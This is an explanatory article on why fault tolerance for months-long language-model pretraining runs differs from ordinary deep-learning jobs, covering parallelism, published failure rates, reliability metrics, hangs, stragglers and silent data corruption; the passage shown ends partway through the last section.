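# Fault tolerance for months-long language-model pretraining runs, and why it differs from that for ordinary deep-learning jobs

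## How does a pretraining run differ from an ordinary deep-learning job?

Pretraining is the first stage in making a large language model. A training program feeds the model a broad corpus, mostly text, and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the corpus well. For the largest models, this takes thousands of processors and weeks or months of continuous work. Meta's pretraining of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 used 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic) for 54 days, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In that time, some of the hardware will break and some of the software will crash. Fault tolerance is the set of methods engineers use to keep the run going through these failures, or to restart it with little lost work.

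Most deep-learning training programs are batch jobs. Someone submits a program with fixed code and settings to a shared cluster, and it runs once to completion. If a machine fails, the cluster's software puts the job back in the queue, and the program restarts from the last file it saved. This remedy predates language models this large, and it also works for a pretraining run, meaning the whole effort to train one large model, however many times the program has to be launched. But it wastes far more computing time in a pretraining run, mainly because the run's processors depend on one another.

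### One training step on many processors

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online guide from the company Hugging Face, divides a training step on a single GPU into three parts. In the forward pass, the program runs a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, it computes the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would alter the prediction error. The optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters, and the next batch begins.

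Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order. According to the guide, DeepSeek's model was trained on 14 trillion tokens (word fragments) in batches of about 60 million, which takes about 230,000 steps. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's clusters of around 100,000 GPUs.

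A large model does not fit on one GPU during training. The GPU would have to hold the parameters, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs 6,480 gigabytes, and a typical training GPU has 80. Storing all this would take 81 GPUs, not counting the memory for intermediate results of the computation. To fit the model in memory and process the large volume of text, engineers divide the work in three ways at once.

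Data parallelism splits each batch of text among several replicas, each a group of processors that together hold one full copy of the model. Because each replica computes different gradients from its share, the replicas average their gradients before the optimizer update so that every copy of the model changes in the same way.

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a layer among several GPUs. Each GPU holds some of the rows or columns of a large matrix, multiplies by its portion, and combines its partial result with those of the other GPUs in its group. This happens several times in every layer and creates so much traffic between GPUs that engineers usually keep a group inside one machine, typically eight GPUs or fewer.

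Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth. Layers 1 to 4 might sit on one GPU and layers 5 to 8 on the next, with intermediate results passing forward and gradients passing back. If the whole batch went through at once, most of the GPUs would sit idle while one worked, so the program splits the batch into small pieces and feeds them in one after another.

Real runs combine all three. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) includes Llama 3 405B in its collection of published layouts. That run used tensor groups of 8, pipelines of 16 stages and 128 replicas, which multiply to the run's 16,384 GPUs. Each replica therefore spans 128 GPUs, and every GPU belongs to three parallel groups at once.

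The members of a group exchange data through collectives, communication operations in which every member must take part. Gradients, for example, are averaged with a collective called all-reduce. A sum over 128 replicas needs all 128 contributions and does not finish if one never arrives.

If one GPU in the Llama 3 layout fails during the forward pass, its seven tensor-parallel partners wait for its partial result. The next pipeline stage gets no input, and soon the whole replica of 128 GPUs stalls. The other 127 replicas finish their own forward and backward passes, then wait at the gradient exchange for the stalled replica. Within about one step, 16,383 healthy GPUs are idle. Wang notes that the first GPU to report a timeout may well be one of the healthy ones.

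In synchronous training, every processor must finish its part of a step before any can begin the next. Even a machine that is slow but still working delays the whole run, because each step takes as long as the slowest machine.

The waiting GPUs also cannot just continue once a technician has replaced the failed one. Salpekar and colleagues explain that collective libraries, the software that performs these exchanges, typically need a complete list of members at the start and cannot change it later. In the standard scheme, every member stops, including the working ones. They all set up their connections again and load the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model, the optimizer's state and the position in the data. The run loses the training done since that checkpoint and has to repeat it.

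### The ordinary batch job and its recovery

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters at Meta, one of 16,000 GPUs and the other of 8,000, that are a good example of how a shared cluster handles failure. Users submit thousands of jobs a day (about 7,200 on the larger cluster) to a scheduler called Slurm, which decides what runs where. Slurm allocates either all of a job's GPUs at once or none of them, which is called gang scheduling, because a synchronous program needs all its GPUs to run. A higher-priority job can displace one that has run for two hours, and every job must end after seven days.

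Every five minutes each machine undergoes health checks, including whether the GPUs respond, whether memory has produced errors that the hardware could not correct, and whether the network links and file systems work. After a serious failure, the scheduler immediately takes the machine out of service and reschedules every job that was using it. After a milder one, it lets the current job finish before removing the machine. A job ended by a failed check automatically returns to the queue under the same ID and later starts on machines that pass.

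The user's own program, however, has to write checkpoints and load them again, because the cluster does not save the job's work. Kokolis and colleagues found that the larger jobs typically save once an hour, so a job that fails loses about half an hour of training on average, plus the time it takes to restart.

This design suits most jobs on these clusters. More than 90% of them are smaller than one eight-GPU machine, and a failure in one wastes little work. The same rules can cause serious problems when a large job fails. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and went back into the queue 35 times, and because it had high priority, its restarts preempted other jobs 548 times.

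A pretraining run of several weeks exceeds the seven-day limit on a single job, so on such a cluster it runs as a chain of separate jobs. Kokolis and colleagues call this chain a "job run" to distinguish it from the single jobs in the scheduler's records.

### Four measures of reliability and efficiency

Mean time to failure (MTTF) is the total running time divided by the number of failures. On Meta's research clusters it was 47.7 days for jobs on 8 GPUs and 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024. If failures arrive at a steady rate, a one-day job has about a 2% chance of an interruption on 8 GPUs and about a 95% chance on 1,024.

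The effective training time ratio (ETTR) is the share of wall-clock time that goes into productive training. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and a full synchronous restart takes up to 10 minutes. A restart that takes the full 10 minutes leaves 8 of every 18 for training, or 44%. This slightly overestimates the ETTR, because some of those 8 minutes would go into repeating steps lost since the last checkpoint. Kokolis and colleagues subtract the repeated steps, along with the time spent restarting and saving checkpoints. They also count time in the queue as lost, and they try to leave out failures caused by the user's own program. Wan and colleagues define ETTR more simply, as productive time divided by the job's wall-clock time. Two runs with the same reported ETTR may therefore have lost different amounts of time.

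Goodput is useful work as a share of the work that was possible, and its definition varies more. Kokolis and colleagues apply it to a whole cluster. At Google, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, multiply three fractions together:

- scheduling goodput, the share of the fleet's capacity that goes to jobs with all their chips available at the same time;
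- runtime goodput, the share of that time in which a job makes progress that survives in a checkpoint;
- program goodput, the ideal computing time divided by the actual one.

If a job saves every hour and fails after 9 hours and 40 minutes, only the first nine hours count, so its runtime goodput is at most 93%. Runtime goodput, the middle of the three fractions, is close to what Meta's researchers call ETTR. The product of all three is a different measure, so a goodput figure is hard to interpret without its definition.

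Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) measures speed while the program is running. It is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) the model needs per second divided by the hardware's theoretical peak. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that ByteDance reached 55.2% MFU with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, equivalent to about 6,800 GPUs working at full speed. Many programs discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* notes that MFU does not count this recomputation.

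MFU and ETTR measure separate losses, so multiplying them gives a run's overall utilization. A run with an MFU of 50% while it trains and an ETTR of 90% averages 45% of the hardware's peak throughput over the whole period.

### What older cluster records show

The best-known comparison of language-model development with general deep-learning work is *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024). It compares six months of records, from March to August 2023, with three older records from general deep-learning clusters. The newer records come from two clusters in Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme datacenter that served only language-model development. The largest pretraining runs have since grown far beyond anything in these four records, but the records still show the contrast clearly.

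| Trace | Owner | Year | Jobs | GPUs in total | Average GPUs per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | Microsoft | 2017 | 113,000 | 2,490 | 1.9 |
| Helios | SenseTime | 2020 | 3.36 million | 6,416 | 3.7 |
| PAI | Alibaba | 2020 | 1.26 million | 6,742 | 0.7 |
| Acme | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2023 | 1.09 million | 4,704 | 6.3 |

(The PAI average can be below one because Alibaba let users request a fraction of a GPU.)

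Jobs in the two Acme clusters used an average of 6.3 GPUs, but GPU time was divided very unevenly among them. In Kalos, the newer cluster, pretraining made up 3.2% of the jobs and used 94.0% of the GPU time. Evaluation jobs, which test a partly trained model on benchmarks, made up 92.9% of the jobs and used 0.8% of the time. Single-GPU jobs took less than 2% of the GPU time in the Acme clusters, compared with more than 68% in Alibaba's cluster.

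The median job in both Acme clusters lasted only two minutes, which is surprising for language-model work and shorter than in any of the older traces. The paper offers several reasons, including faster hardware, more GPUs per job and the roughly 40% of jobs that failed, often soon after the start. But the mix of jobs probably matters most. In Kalos, more than nine jobs in ten are evaluations, so they largely determine the median. Evaluations closely resemble the older kind of batch job, because they typically need fewer than four GPUs, finish quickly and seldom fail. Only 6.7% of the evaluation tasks in Kalos ran into an error, and the logs contain no GPU failure among them.

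So the distinction is between pretraining runs and other jobs. Most jobs in a language-model laboratory belong in the same category as training a 2017 image classifier.

Even the pretraining jobs in the trace were surprisingly short. Their median duration was less than ten times that of other kinds of job, and fewer than 5% of all jobs lasted more than a day. The paper attributes this to frequent failures. A scheduler logs every launch as a new job, so a weeks-long run that keeps failing appears as a series of fairly short jobs. Job statistics are therefore a poor guide to how long pretraining takes.

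More recent data from a smaller cluster show much the same pattern. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) followed a single medical-language project on 800 GPUs in Japan, where a team continued pretraining two existing models of about 70 billion parameters between December 2024 and March 2025. Single-machine jobs made up 76.9% of all jobs but used 1.8% of the GPU time, while jobs on 17 or more machines made up 3.3% and used 73.3%. Most jobs finished within tens of minutes, but 13.6% of those on 17 to 32 machines ran for more than a week without a break.

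In that project, jobs that ended in failure accounted for only 0.3% of GPU time. Konishi and colleagues caution against concluding from this that failures hardly matter, because users cancelled some jobs by hand after a hardware fault and the scheduler did not log those as failures. The cluster was also about a twentieth the size of the one used to train Llama 3.

### Scale, duration and changing code

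Three differences set a pretraining run apart from the jobs that automatic requeueing serves well.

The most obvious difference is scale. Jiang and colleagues point out that a network such as ResNet, a standard image classifier, needs tens or hundreds of GPUs on a cluster that many jobs share, whereas a single language-model job can take tens of thousands and occupy the whole cluster. More parts mean more frequent failures, and each failure idles more hardware. Scale also makes recovery harder. A small job that fails can restart on other machines before anyone knows which of the old ones was faulty. A run that fills the cluster can't do this because, as Wan and colleagues observe, there are never enough spare machines to replace all of the ones it uses. Engineers therefore have to find the faulty machines before training can resume, while thousands of GPUs stand idle.

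The longer a run lasts, the more compute each inefficiency wastes. If an evaluation on four GPUs fails after ten minutes, someone runs it again. The 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining on 16,384 GPUs come to about 21 million GPU-hours, so each percentage point of lost time wastes about 210,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU working for 24 years. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat. Faults too rare to matter in a one-day job also become likely over several weeks.

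The third difference is that engineers keep changing the program during a pretraining run, partly to make it faster and partly because later stages of training need different data and methods. An ordinary batch job keeps the same code and settings throughout. Wan and colleagues show ten days of one run at ByteDance on 1,000 GPUs, in which the program started 28 times, sometimes because the infrastructure had failed and sometimes because the engineers had changed something. Automatic requeueing relies on the program being sound and needing only a healthy machine. If a recently changed program crashes, the engineers cannot tell at once whether to replace a machine or undo the change.

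## How often does a run fail as it grows larger and longer?

Every machine added to a run brings its own risk of failure. Call each machine a node, usually with eight GPUs, and suppose that a node fails r times a day on average. In a short time t, one node then has a chance of about r × t of failing. If failures are independent, so that one makes no other more or less likely, the chance that any of N nodes fails in that time is about N × r × t. In synchronous training one failed node stops everything, so the run fails at a rate of N × r per day, and its mean time to failure is

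MTTF = 1 / (N × r)

Doubling the number of nodes halves the time between failures.

To get the chance that a job of length T finishes without a failure, divide T into n short intervals. The job gets through each one with a probability of about 1 − T / (n × MTTF). Multiplying the n probabilities together and letting n grow very large gives

P(no failure) = exp(−T / MTTF)

The expected number of failures is T / MTTF, which equals N × r × T.

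How often a run fails therefore depends only on its size, while its total number of failures depends on size times duration. At a rate of 10 failures per 1,000 node-days (a node-day is one node running for one day), a run on 1,000 nodes for a day and a run on 10 nodes for 100 days would each have 10 failures on average. If each failure wastes ten minutes, both runs lose 100 minutes, which is 7% of the large run's time and 0.07% of the small run's. Making a run longer doesn't change the share of time it loses, as long as the failure rate holds steady.

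An 8-GPU job on Meta's research clusters has a mean time to failure of 47.7 days. It almost always gets through one day and would have a 32% chance of getting through 54, so a patient user could start again after each failure. Meta's Llama 3 run, with 16,384 GPUs, had an unexpected interruption about every 3.1 hours over 54 days. At that rate, it had a 72% chance of getting through any given hour, a 0.04% chance of getting through a day, and about a 1 in 10^182 chance of getting through all 54 days without a stop.

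Duration matters more for rare faults. A defect that causes one failure in every 10 million GPU-hours would affect only about one in 52,000 one-day jobs on 8 GPUs, and nobody would bother to look for it. The Llama 3 run used about 21 million GPU-hours, so the same defect would cause about two failures on average.

### Eleven months on Meta's research clusters

Kokolis and colleagues compared the formula with 11 months of records from Meta's two research clusters. The records cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours on A100s, an Nvidia GPU one generation older than the H100s used for Llama 3. Dividing the 47.7 days for one node by 128 gives 8.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs, about 13% above the measured 7.9 hours.

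Hardware failures affected 0.2% of the jobs in the study, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the runtime. This would be expected if risk grows with the number of nodes multiplied by the hours they run, since most failures would then occur in the few large, long jobs.

Kokolis and colleagues also projected the MTTF of jobs much larger than those they had observed, and got 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours (14 minutes) for 131,072. These projections are consistent with each other but not with the measured 7.9 hours, which would scale to about half an hour at 16,384 GPUs. The projections correspond to about 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, and the measured MTTFs to between 21 and 24. The two sets of figures are presumably based on counts of different failures. The choice of rate changes any extrapolation from this study by a factor of more than three.

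The failure rate also varied over the 11 months, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. For a run on 16,384 GPUs, that range means a failure every 4.7 hours at the lowest rate and every 40 minutes at the highest. A one-day job may never encounter a period of frequent failures, but a run of several months probably will, so its engineers have to prepare for a failure rate well above the average.

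### The Llama 3 count

The best-known failure figures for a single pretraining run are those Meta published in 2024 for Llama 3 405B. The run had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update firmware or change the training setup. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours (Tom's Hardware, *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*).

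Later papers often quote a different interval, 2.78 hours, which is the run's 1,296 hours divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Dividing by only the 419 unexpected ones gives 3.1 hours. Wan and colleagues describe the 2.78 hours as the time between hardware failures, but the 466 interruptions also include software bugs. In *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026) of Meta attribute more than 70% of the interruptions to hardware, so hardware failures alone came roughly every four hours.

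The Llama 3 run went longer between failures than the research-cluster projection of 1.8 hours for the same number of GPUs. The comparison is rough because Llama 3 used newer hardware and its count includes software failures. Including software failures should have shortened the interval, though, so the hardware was probably more reliable than projected.

### GPU-hours per interruption

Hours between failures are hard to compare across runs of different sizes. Multiplying them by the number of GPUs gives the average GPU-hours per interruption, which removes the effect of size if the linear law holds. A higher figure means a more reliable run. The table lists this figure for five cases.

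| Run | Arithmetic | GPU-hours per interruption | What counts as an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 16,384 GPUs | 16,384 × 54 days × 24 h = 21.2 million; ÷ 419 | 51,000 | Unexpected stops from hardware or software, without the 47 planned ones |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 1,000 servers × 8 GPUs × 24 h = 192,000; ÷ 2.3 | 83,000 | Stops from hardware, software bugs, corrupted numbers or host maintenance |
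| Meta's Prometheus cluster, Muse Wonder runs | Meta gives the result directly | 47,000, later over 54,000 | Almost any fault that forces a return to the last checkpoint |
| ByteDance dense model, 9,600 GPUs | 9,600 × 90 days × 24 h = 20.7 million; ÷ 155 | 134,000 | Failures that the recovery system resolved, without 20 manual restarts |
| ByteDance mixture-of-experts model, 9,600 GPUs | 9,600 × 30 days × 24 h = 6.9 million; ÷ 94 | 74,000 | Failures that the recovery system resolved, without 31 manual restarts |

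The second row uses a rate that Salpekar and colleagues report for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server had eight GPUs, as was standard for Meta's H100 machines, the job stopped about every 2.6 hours, compared with every 3.1 hours for Llama 3, which ran on half as many GPUs. The interval shrank by much less than half because the daily rate per 1,000 servers had fallen from 3.8 interruptions to 2.3, which offset most of the effect of doubling the GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the improvement to work on specific GPU faults and to quick removal of GPUs that misbehaved. Their list of 678 unexpected interruptions is fairly inclusive, with 48 software bugs and 42 cases of host maintenance, so a narrow definition doesn't explain the lower rate.

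Prometheus, Meta's newest large cluster, is in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions during the training of Meta's Muse Wonder models. This average covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scores on its own output. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the figure to more than 54,000, which is still about a third below that of the older 32,000-GPU job.

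ByteDance's counts come from a three-month run of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token. Wan and colleagues list 175 resolved incidents in the dense run and 125 in the mixture-of-experts run, including manual restarts. Counting those restarts lowers the figures to 118,000 and 55,000 GPU-hours per incident.

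ByteDance's dense run has the best figure in the table, but its count may leave out failures that were resolved by simply restarting on the same machines. The count covers incidents that the system resolved by removing machines, updating the code in place or undoing a code change. Wan and colleagues report that simple restarts resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 jobs of at least this size. If the dense run's count leaves out a similar share, the true figure is closer to 103,000.

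Chance explains little of the spread. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 5% for a count of 419 and about 10% for a count of 94, much smaller than the differences between the rows. Some of the differences must come from the definitions, but two runs on the same 9,600-GPU cluster, counted the same way by the same team, still differ by a factor of 1.8. The mixture-of-experts model needed many custom optimizations, which Wan and colleagues say made code rollbacks and manual restarts more likely. It also had more explicit failures per month, 72 against 43, and most of those led to the removal of a machine. GPU-hours per interruption therefore depend on the program and the period as well as the hardware.

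### A failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues expect an interruption every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours, which is a higher rate than for any run in the table. Their own 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Scaled linearly to 12,500 servers, that gives 28.75 a day, or one every 50 minutes. The Llama 3 rate gives one every 30 minutes, and the first Prometheus rate one every 28. The 18-minute figure would be right only if each GPU in the larger system caused interruptions nearly three times as often as in the 32,000-GPU job.

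The number's source is unclear, because the paper's introduction describes it as an estimate from Meta's studies, but a later passage attributes it to production data. The team ran its full-scale experiment on 98,000 GPUs only once and briefly, so it can't have supplied a reliable failure rate.

The 18-minute figure closely matches the projections by Kokolis and colleagues, which correspond to 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, or one every 18 minutes on 12,500 nodes. Both papers come from Meta, so the figure may well be an extrapolation from the older A100 research clusters, though this is only a guess from the arithmetic. If it is correct, the measurement from 32,000 H100s is the better starting point.

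The case for abandoning synchronous restarts at this scale depends heavily on this difference. With a ten-minute restart, a failure every 50 minutes would leave 80% of the time for training instead of 44%. Losing a fifth of the training time on 100,000 GPUs would still be very expensive.

The failure rate per GPU could still be higher in a larger run. Salpekar and colleagues describe a 100,000-GPU system that spans several datacenter buildings, with direct links between the top layers of network switches in each. These links add to the number of parts per GPU, and the linear law holds only if that number stays the same. Larger runs can also expose software bugs that never appeared in smaller tests. These are reasons to expect some increase, but the paper includes no measurement that would justify a factor of three.

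### Failures that are not independent

Wan and colleagues treat machine failures as independent when they decide how many spare machines to keep. In their experience, most failures involve a single node, and simultaneous failures of several nodes are extremely rare. But in their recovery tests, they assign a 1% probability to a switch failure that takes 32 machines offline at once.

Newer hardware makes such shared failures more important. Nvidia's recent systems connect 72 GPUs in a rack so closely that they act almost as a single machine. For these racks, Quirk and colleagues use a mean time between failures of 20,000 hours for each two-GPU tray and 10,000 hours for rack-level faults. A rack has 36 trays, so it would average 1.8 tray failures and 0.1 rack-level failures per 1,000 hours. If a rack-level fault disables all 72 GPUs, such faults make up only one failure in 19 but two-thirds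 of the GPUs lost, at 7.2 per 1,000 hours compared with 3.6 from tray failures.

A synchronous run stops once whether it loses two GPUs or 72 at the same time. A given number of GPU failures therefore causes fewer interruptions when GPUs fail together than when they fail independently, and a formula that treats every GPU loss as a separate event predicts too many interruptions. But each shared failure is harder to recover from, because the run needs more replacements at once and may lose both a checkpoint and its backup copy if they were in the same rack.

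Combining the tray and rack rates gives about 38,000 GPU-hours per hardware failure, or one every 23 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. This is closer to the 18-minute claim than the H100 data are. However, the tray and rack rates are inputs to a planning model, and the measured Prometheus rate, which includes more than hardware failures, is better.

Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose the rate is 2.5 per 1,000 node-days half the time and 17.5 the other half. A one-day job on 1,024 GPUs then has a 73% chance of finishing without a failure when the rate is low and an 11% chance when it is high, or 42% on average. Putting the average rate of 10 into the exponential formula gives only 28%, so the formula understates a short job's chance of avoiding failure when the rate varies. A long run has about as many failures as the average rate implies, but many of them occur close together, when the run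 is most likely to run out of spare machines.

Some machines also fail more often than others. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced all 37 interruptions from invalid or silently corrupted numbers to seven servers. If all of the roughly 4,000 servers had been equally at risk, the 37 faults would most likely have struck 37 different ones. A few bad machines can therefore raise the failure rate of the whole run, and finding them early lowers it. But many machines can also share a defect. Storage failures increased during the same job because of a bug in the drives' firmware, and such a bug can affect any machine with the same drive.

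The failure rate may also change over the course of a run. Wan and colleagues saw more frequent failures and slowdowns late in both ByteDance runs. They attribute this partly to new code for training on longer texts and partly to the prolonged training itself, which they say made the cluster more vulnerable. They don't separate the two effects, so we can't tell from their data how much the hardware deteriorated.

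### New hardware starts out much worse

Of these failure rates, the one on Prometheus changed the most. At first the cluster had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian-language summary of The Register's reporting on Meta's account. That is one interruption per 192 GPU-hours, so a synchronous job on 8,000 GPUs would have stopped every 86 seconds, after perhaps four training steps of the length Meta reports for its largest runs.

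A year later the rate had fallen by 99%, to about 11 a day. One difficulty was the number of links between GPUs in the new racks. Each group of closely connected GPUs had grown from 8 to 72, and the cluster had more than 600,000 such links. Even a small loss of signal quality made links drop and reconnect repeatedly. Meta responded with continuous monitoring and stress tests to find weak links before a rack went into use.

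The published Prometheus figures do not fully agree. Eleven interruptions a day on 8,000 GPUs is about 17,500 GPU-hours per interruption, well below the 47,000 that Lee and colleagues report for the Muse Wonder runs. The figure of 11 may come from an earlier date or cover a broader set of jobs. The published targets are closer to each other. Meta wants two interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs, or 96,000 GPU-hours per interruption, and ServerNews gives the goal as 100,000.

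No formula based only on the number of GPUs would have predicted a 99% improvement on the same cluster. The linear law works best for comparing sizes within one mature generation of hardware, as on Meta's A100 clusters. A failure rate from an old generation can be wrong for a new one by far more than the threefold gap behind the 18-minute claim, at least in the first months.

Hardware also has to become more reliable as jobs grow. Meta plans to expand Prometheus to about a million GPUs working in lockstep. At the current 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption, a single job of that size would be interrupted about every three minutes. Reaching the target of 100,000 GPU-hours would lengthen the interval to six minutes, but a full synchronous restart can take ten minutes on a tenth as many GPUs.

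## What goes wrong, and why is the cause hard to find?

ByteDance's training platform had 55,365 incidents over three months. Wan and colleagues sort the platform's incidents into three classes. An explicit failure leaves a clear sign, such as an error message or an exit code. In an implicit failure, the job hangs, slows down or starts producing strange numbers, and nothing indicates where the trouble began. A manual restart is a deliberate stop, usually to change the code or the data.

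| Class | Incident | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Explicit | Overloaded CPU | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| Explicit | CPU out of memory | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Explicit | Disk full | 2,755 | 5.0% |
| Explicit | Nine other kinds | 5,302 | 9.6% |
| Implicit | Hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Implicit | Drop in MFU | 442 | 0.8% |
| Implicit | NaN value | 148 | 0.3% |
| Manual restart | Change to code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

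(CUDA is Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. NaN stands for "not a number", the result a computer gives for undefined arithmetic such as zero divided by zero.)

These incidents come from 778,135 jobs of all sizes, so the shares may be quite different for a large pretraining run. In ByteDance's two runs on 9,600 GPUs, implicit failures made up 15% and 18% of the resolved incidents, compared with 11% of all incidents on the platform.

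Salpekar and colleagues provide a better guide to large runs in their list for Meta's pretraining job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 678 unexpected interruptions.

| Component or cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on the GPU | 155 | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices (parts on a machine's internal connections) | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in the collective library | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 50 | 7.4% |
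| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Host maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Operating-system kernel faults | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Silent data corruption and numerical faults | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Everything else | 50 | 7.4% |

Meta classes 78% of these interruptions as hardware-related. GPU memory is at the top of its list, but ByteDance recorded only 188 GPU memory errors, or 0.3% of its incidents. Much of this gap probably comes from how each company counted. Meta's engineers mostly listed the part found to be at fault, while ByteDance's listed what they saw first, and a broken memory chip may first appear as a CUDA error. ByteDance's platform also runs hundreds of thousands of jobs from many users, so one would expect full disks and overloaded CPUs there.

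The timeouts in Meta's list are an exception, because a timeout is a symptom rather than a cause. They are presumably hangs that nobody traced to a specific component.

Explicit failures are usually quick to deal with. ByteDance's engineers notice one within about a minute and find its source in another 2 to 15 minutes. Implicit failures, which include hangs, slowdowns and corrupted numbers, take much longer, each for different reasons.

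### Hangs

A hang starts when one process stops making progress without crashing, and the rest of the run ends up waiting for it. Wan and colleagues describe a hang that began on one of 16 machines and stopped all of them, in several different places. Machine 15, which held the last stage of a pipeline, stalled in a collective operation during the backward pass. Machines 12, 13 and 14, which held the earlier stages of the same pipeline, got stuck while passing gradients to one another. The other 12 machines finished their backward pass and waited at the gradient exchange.

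Waiting in a collective is a normal part of every training step, so the software reports no error; the logs just stop. The collective library eventually times out, but at ByteDance the limit was 30 or 60 minutes. On 9,600 GPUs, a 30-minute wait wastes 4,800 GPU-hours before anyone starts looking for the cause.

Finding the cause can take longer than the timeout. ByteDance's engineers needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand a communication hang caused by CUDA errors. Another run hung during model evaluation, and the suspected source was a pipeline of six machines. It took several days of stress tests to show that two of them had GPUs with defective cores, but the run had already continued without all six.

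### Stragglers

A straggler, or slow machine, delays every other machine in every step. Computing speed, network traffic and storage traffic therefore fall across the whole run at once, and the slow machine's monitoring graphs look much like those of the healthy ones. The cause can also be unexpected. In one case at ByteDance, a diagnostic tool had removed a frequency lock that engineers had set on the GPUs, which then ran at a lower clock speed.

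Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, estimated how much time stragglers cost 3,079 pretraining jobs at ByteDance. The jobs ran between January and May 2024 on at least 128 GPUs each. A profiling tool had recorded the start and end of each main computation and data transfer in about a tenth of the training steps. The researchers replaced the recorded durations with typical ones, using the mean for computations of the same kind and the median for transfers. They then simulated the job again, starting each operation as soon as the ones it depended on had finished. The slowdown is

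S = T / T_ideal

where T is the simulated time with the recorded durations and T_ideal is the time with the typical ones. The share of GPU-hours wasted is 1 − 1/S, so a job with a slowdown of 1.25 wastes 20%. To test the simulator, they deliberately slowed one GPU in a small job by three different amounts. The job took 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03 times as long as normal, and the simulator's estimates were 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

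Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10% and wasted 10.4% of all the GPU-hours. Faulty machines were seldom the main reason. When Lin and colleagues gave normal timings to only the slowest 3% of GPUs in each slowed job, this removed more than half of the slowdown in just 1.7% of those jobs. An uneven division of work was much more common:

- The last pipeline stage has to score every word in the vocabulary and compute the prediction error, which in one test took over nine times as long as an ordinary layer. This stage accounted for at least half of the slowdown in 39.3% of the jobs.
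- Attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, needs work proportional to the square of a text's length. One text of 32,000 tokens therefore takes 32 times as much of this work as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, although the total length is the same. Uneven text lengths affected 21.4% of the jobs.
- Python, the language of the training program, occasionally pauses a process for hundreds of milliseconds to free memory. Each process pauses at a different moment, and each pause holds up all the others. Making the processes pause together sped up one job by 12.6%.

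Most steps in a slowed job were slow by about the same factor, which suggests a lasting cause. A job that is slow from its first step never shows a drop in MFU, which may explain why such drops make up only 0.8% of ByteDance's recorded incidents when more than two-fifths of the jobs in the study were noticeably slow. The slowness doesn't lower the job's ETTR either, because slow training still counts as productive time.

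For the largest runs, hardware matters more than the 1.7% suggests. Jobs with faulty machines had an average slowdown of 3.04, compared with 1.28 for slowed jobs in general, so they wasted about two-thirds of their GPU-hours. Every job that ran more than three times slower than it should have was a large one, with fewer than 3% of its GPUs responsible. (Across all jobs, size and slowdown showed no clear link, perhaps because engineers watch and tune the largest jobs more closely.)

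The study may also have missed some hardware trouble. It covers only 38.2% of the cluster's jobs, which account for 56.4% of the GPU-hours, and leaves out any job that restarted more than 15 times. It cannot detect a slow GPU inside a tensor-parallel group if that GPU delays every piece of the batch. ByteDance runs health checks on its machines, but according to *GUARD*, a paper on slow machines in large training clusters, such checks mostly test whether a machine works correctly and often miss one that is merely slow.

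### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. The replicas of the model add their gradients together, so if one GPU computes a wrong gradient, every replica updates its parameters with the same wrong sum. The replicas still match after the update, so comparing them does not reveal the error. If the wrong value is a NaN, the sum is also NaN.

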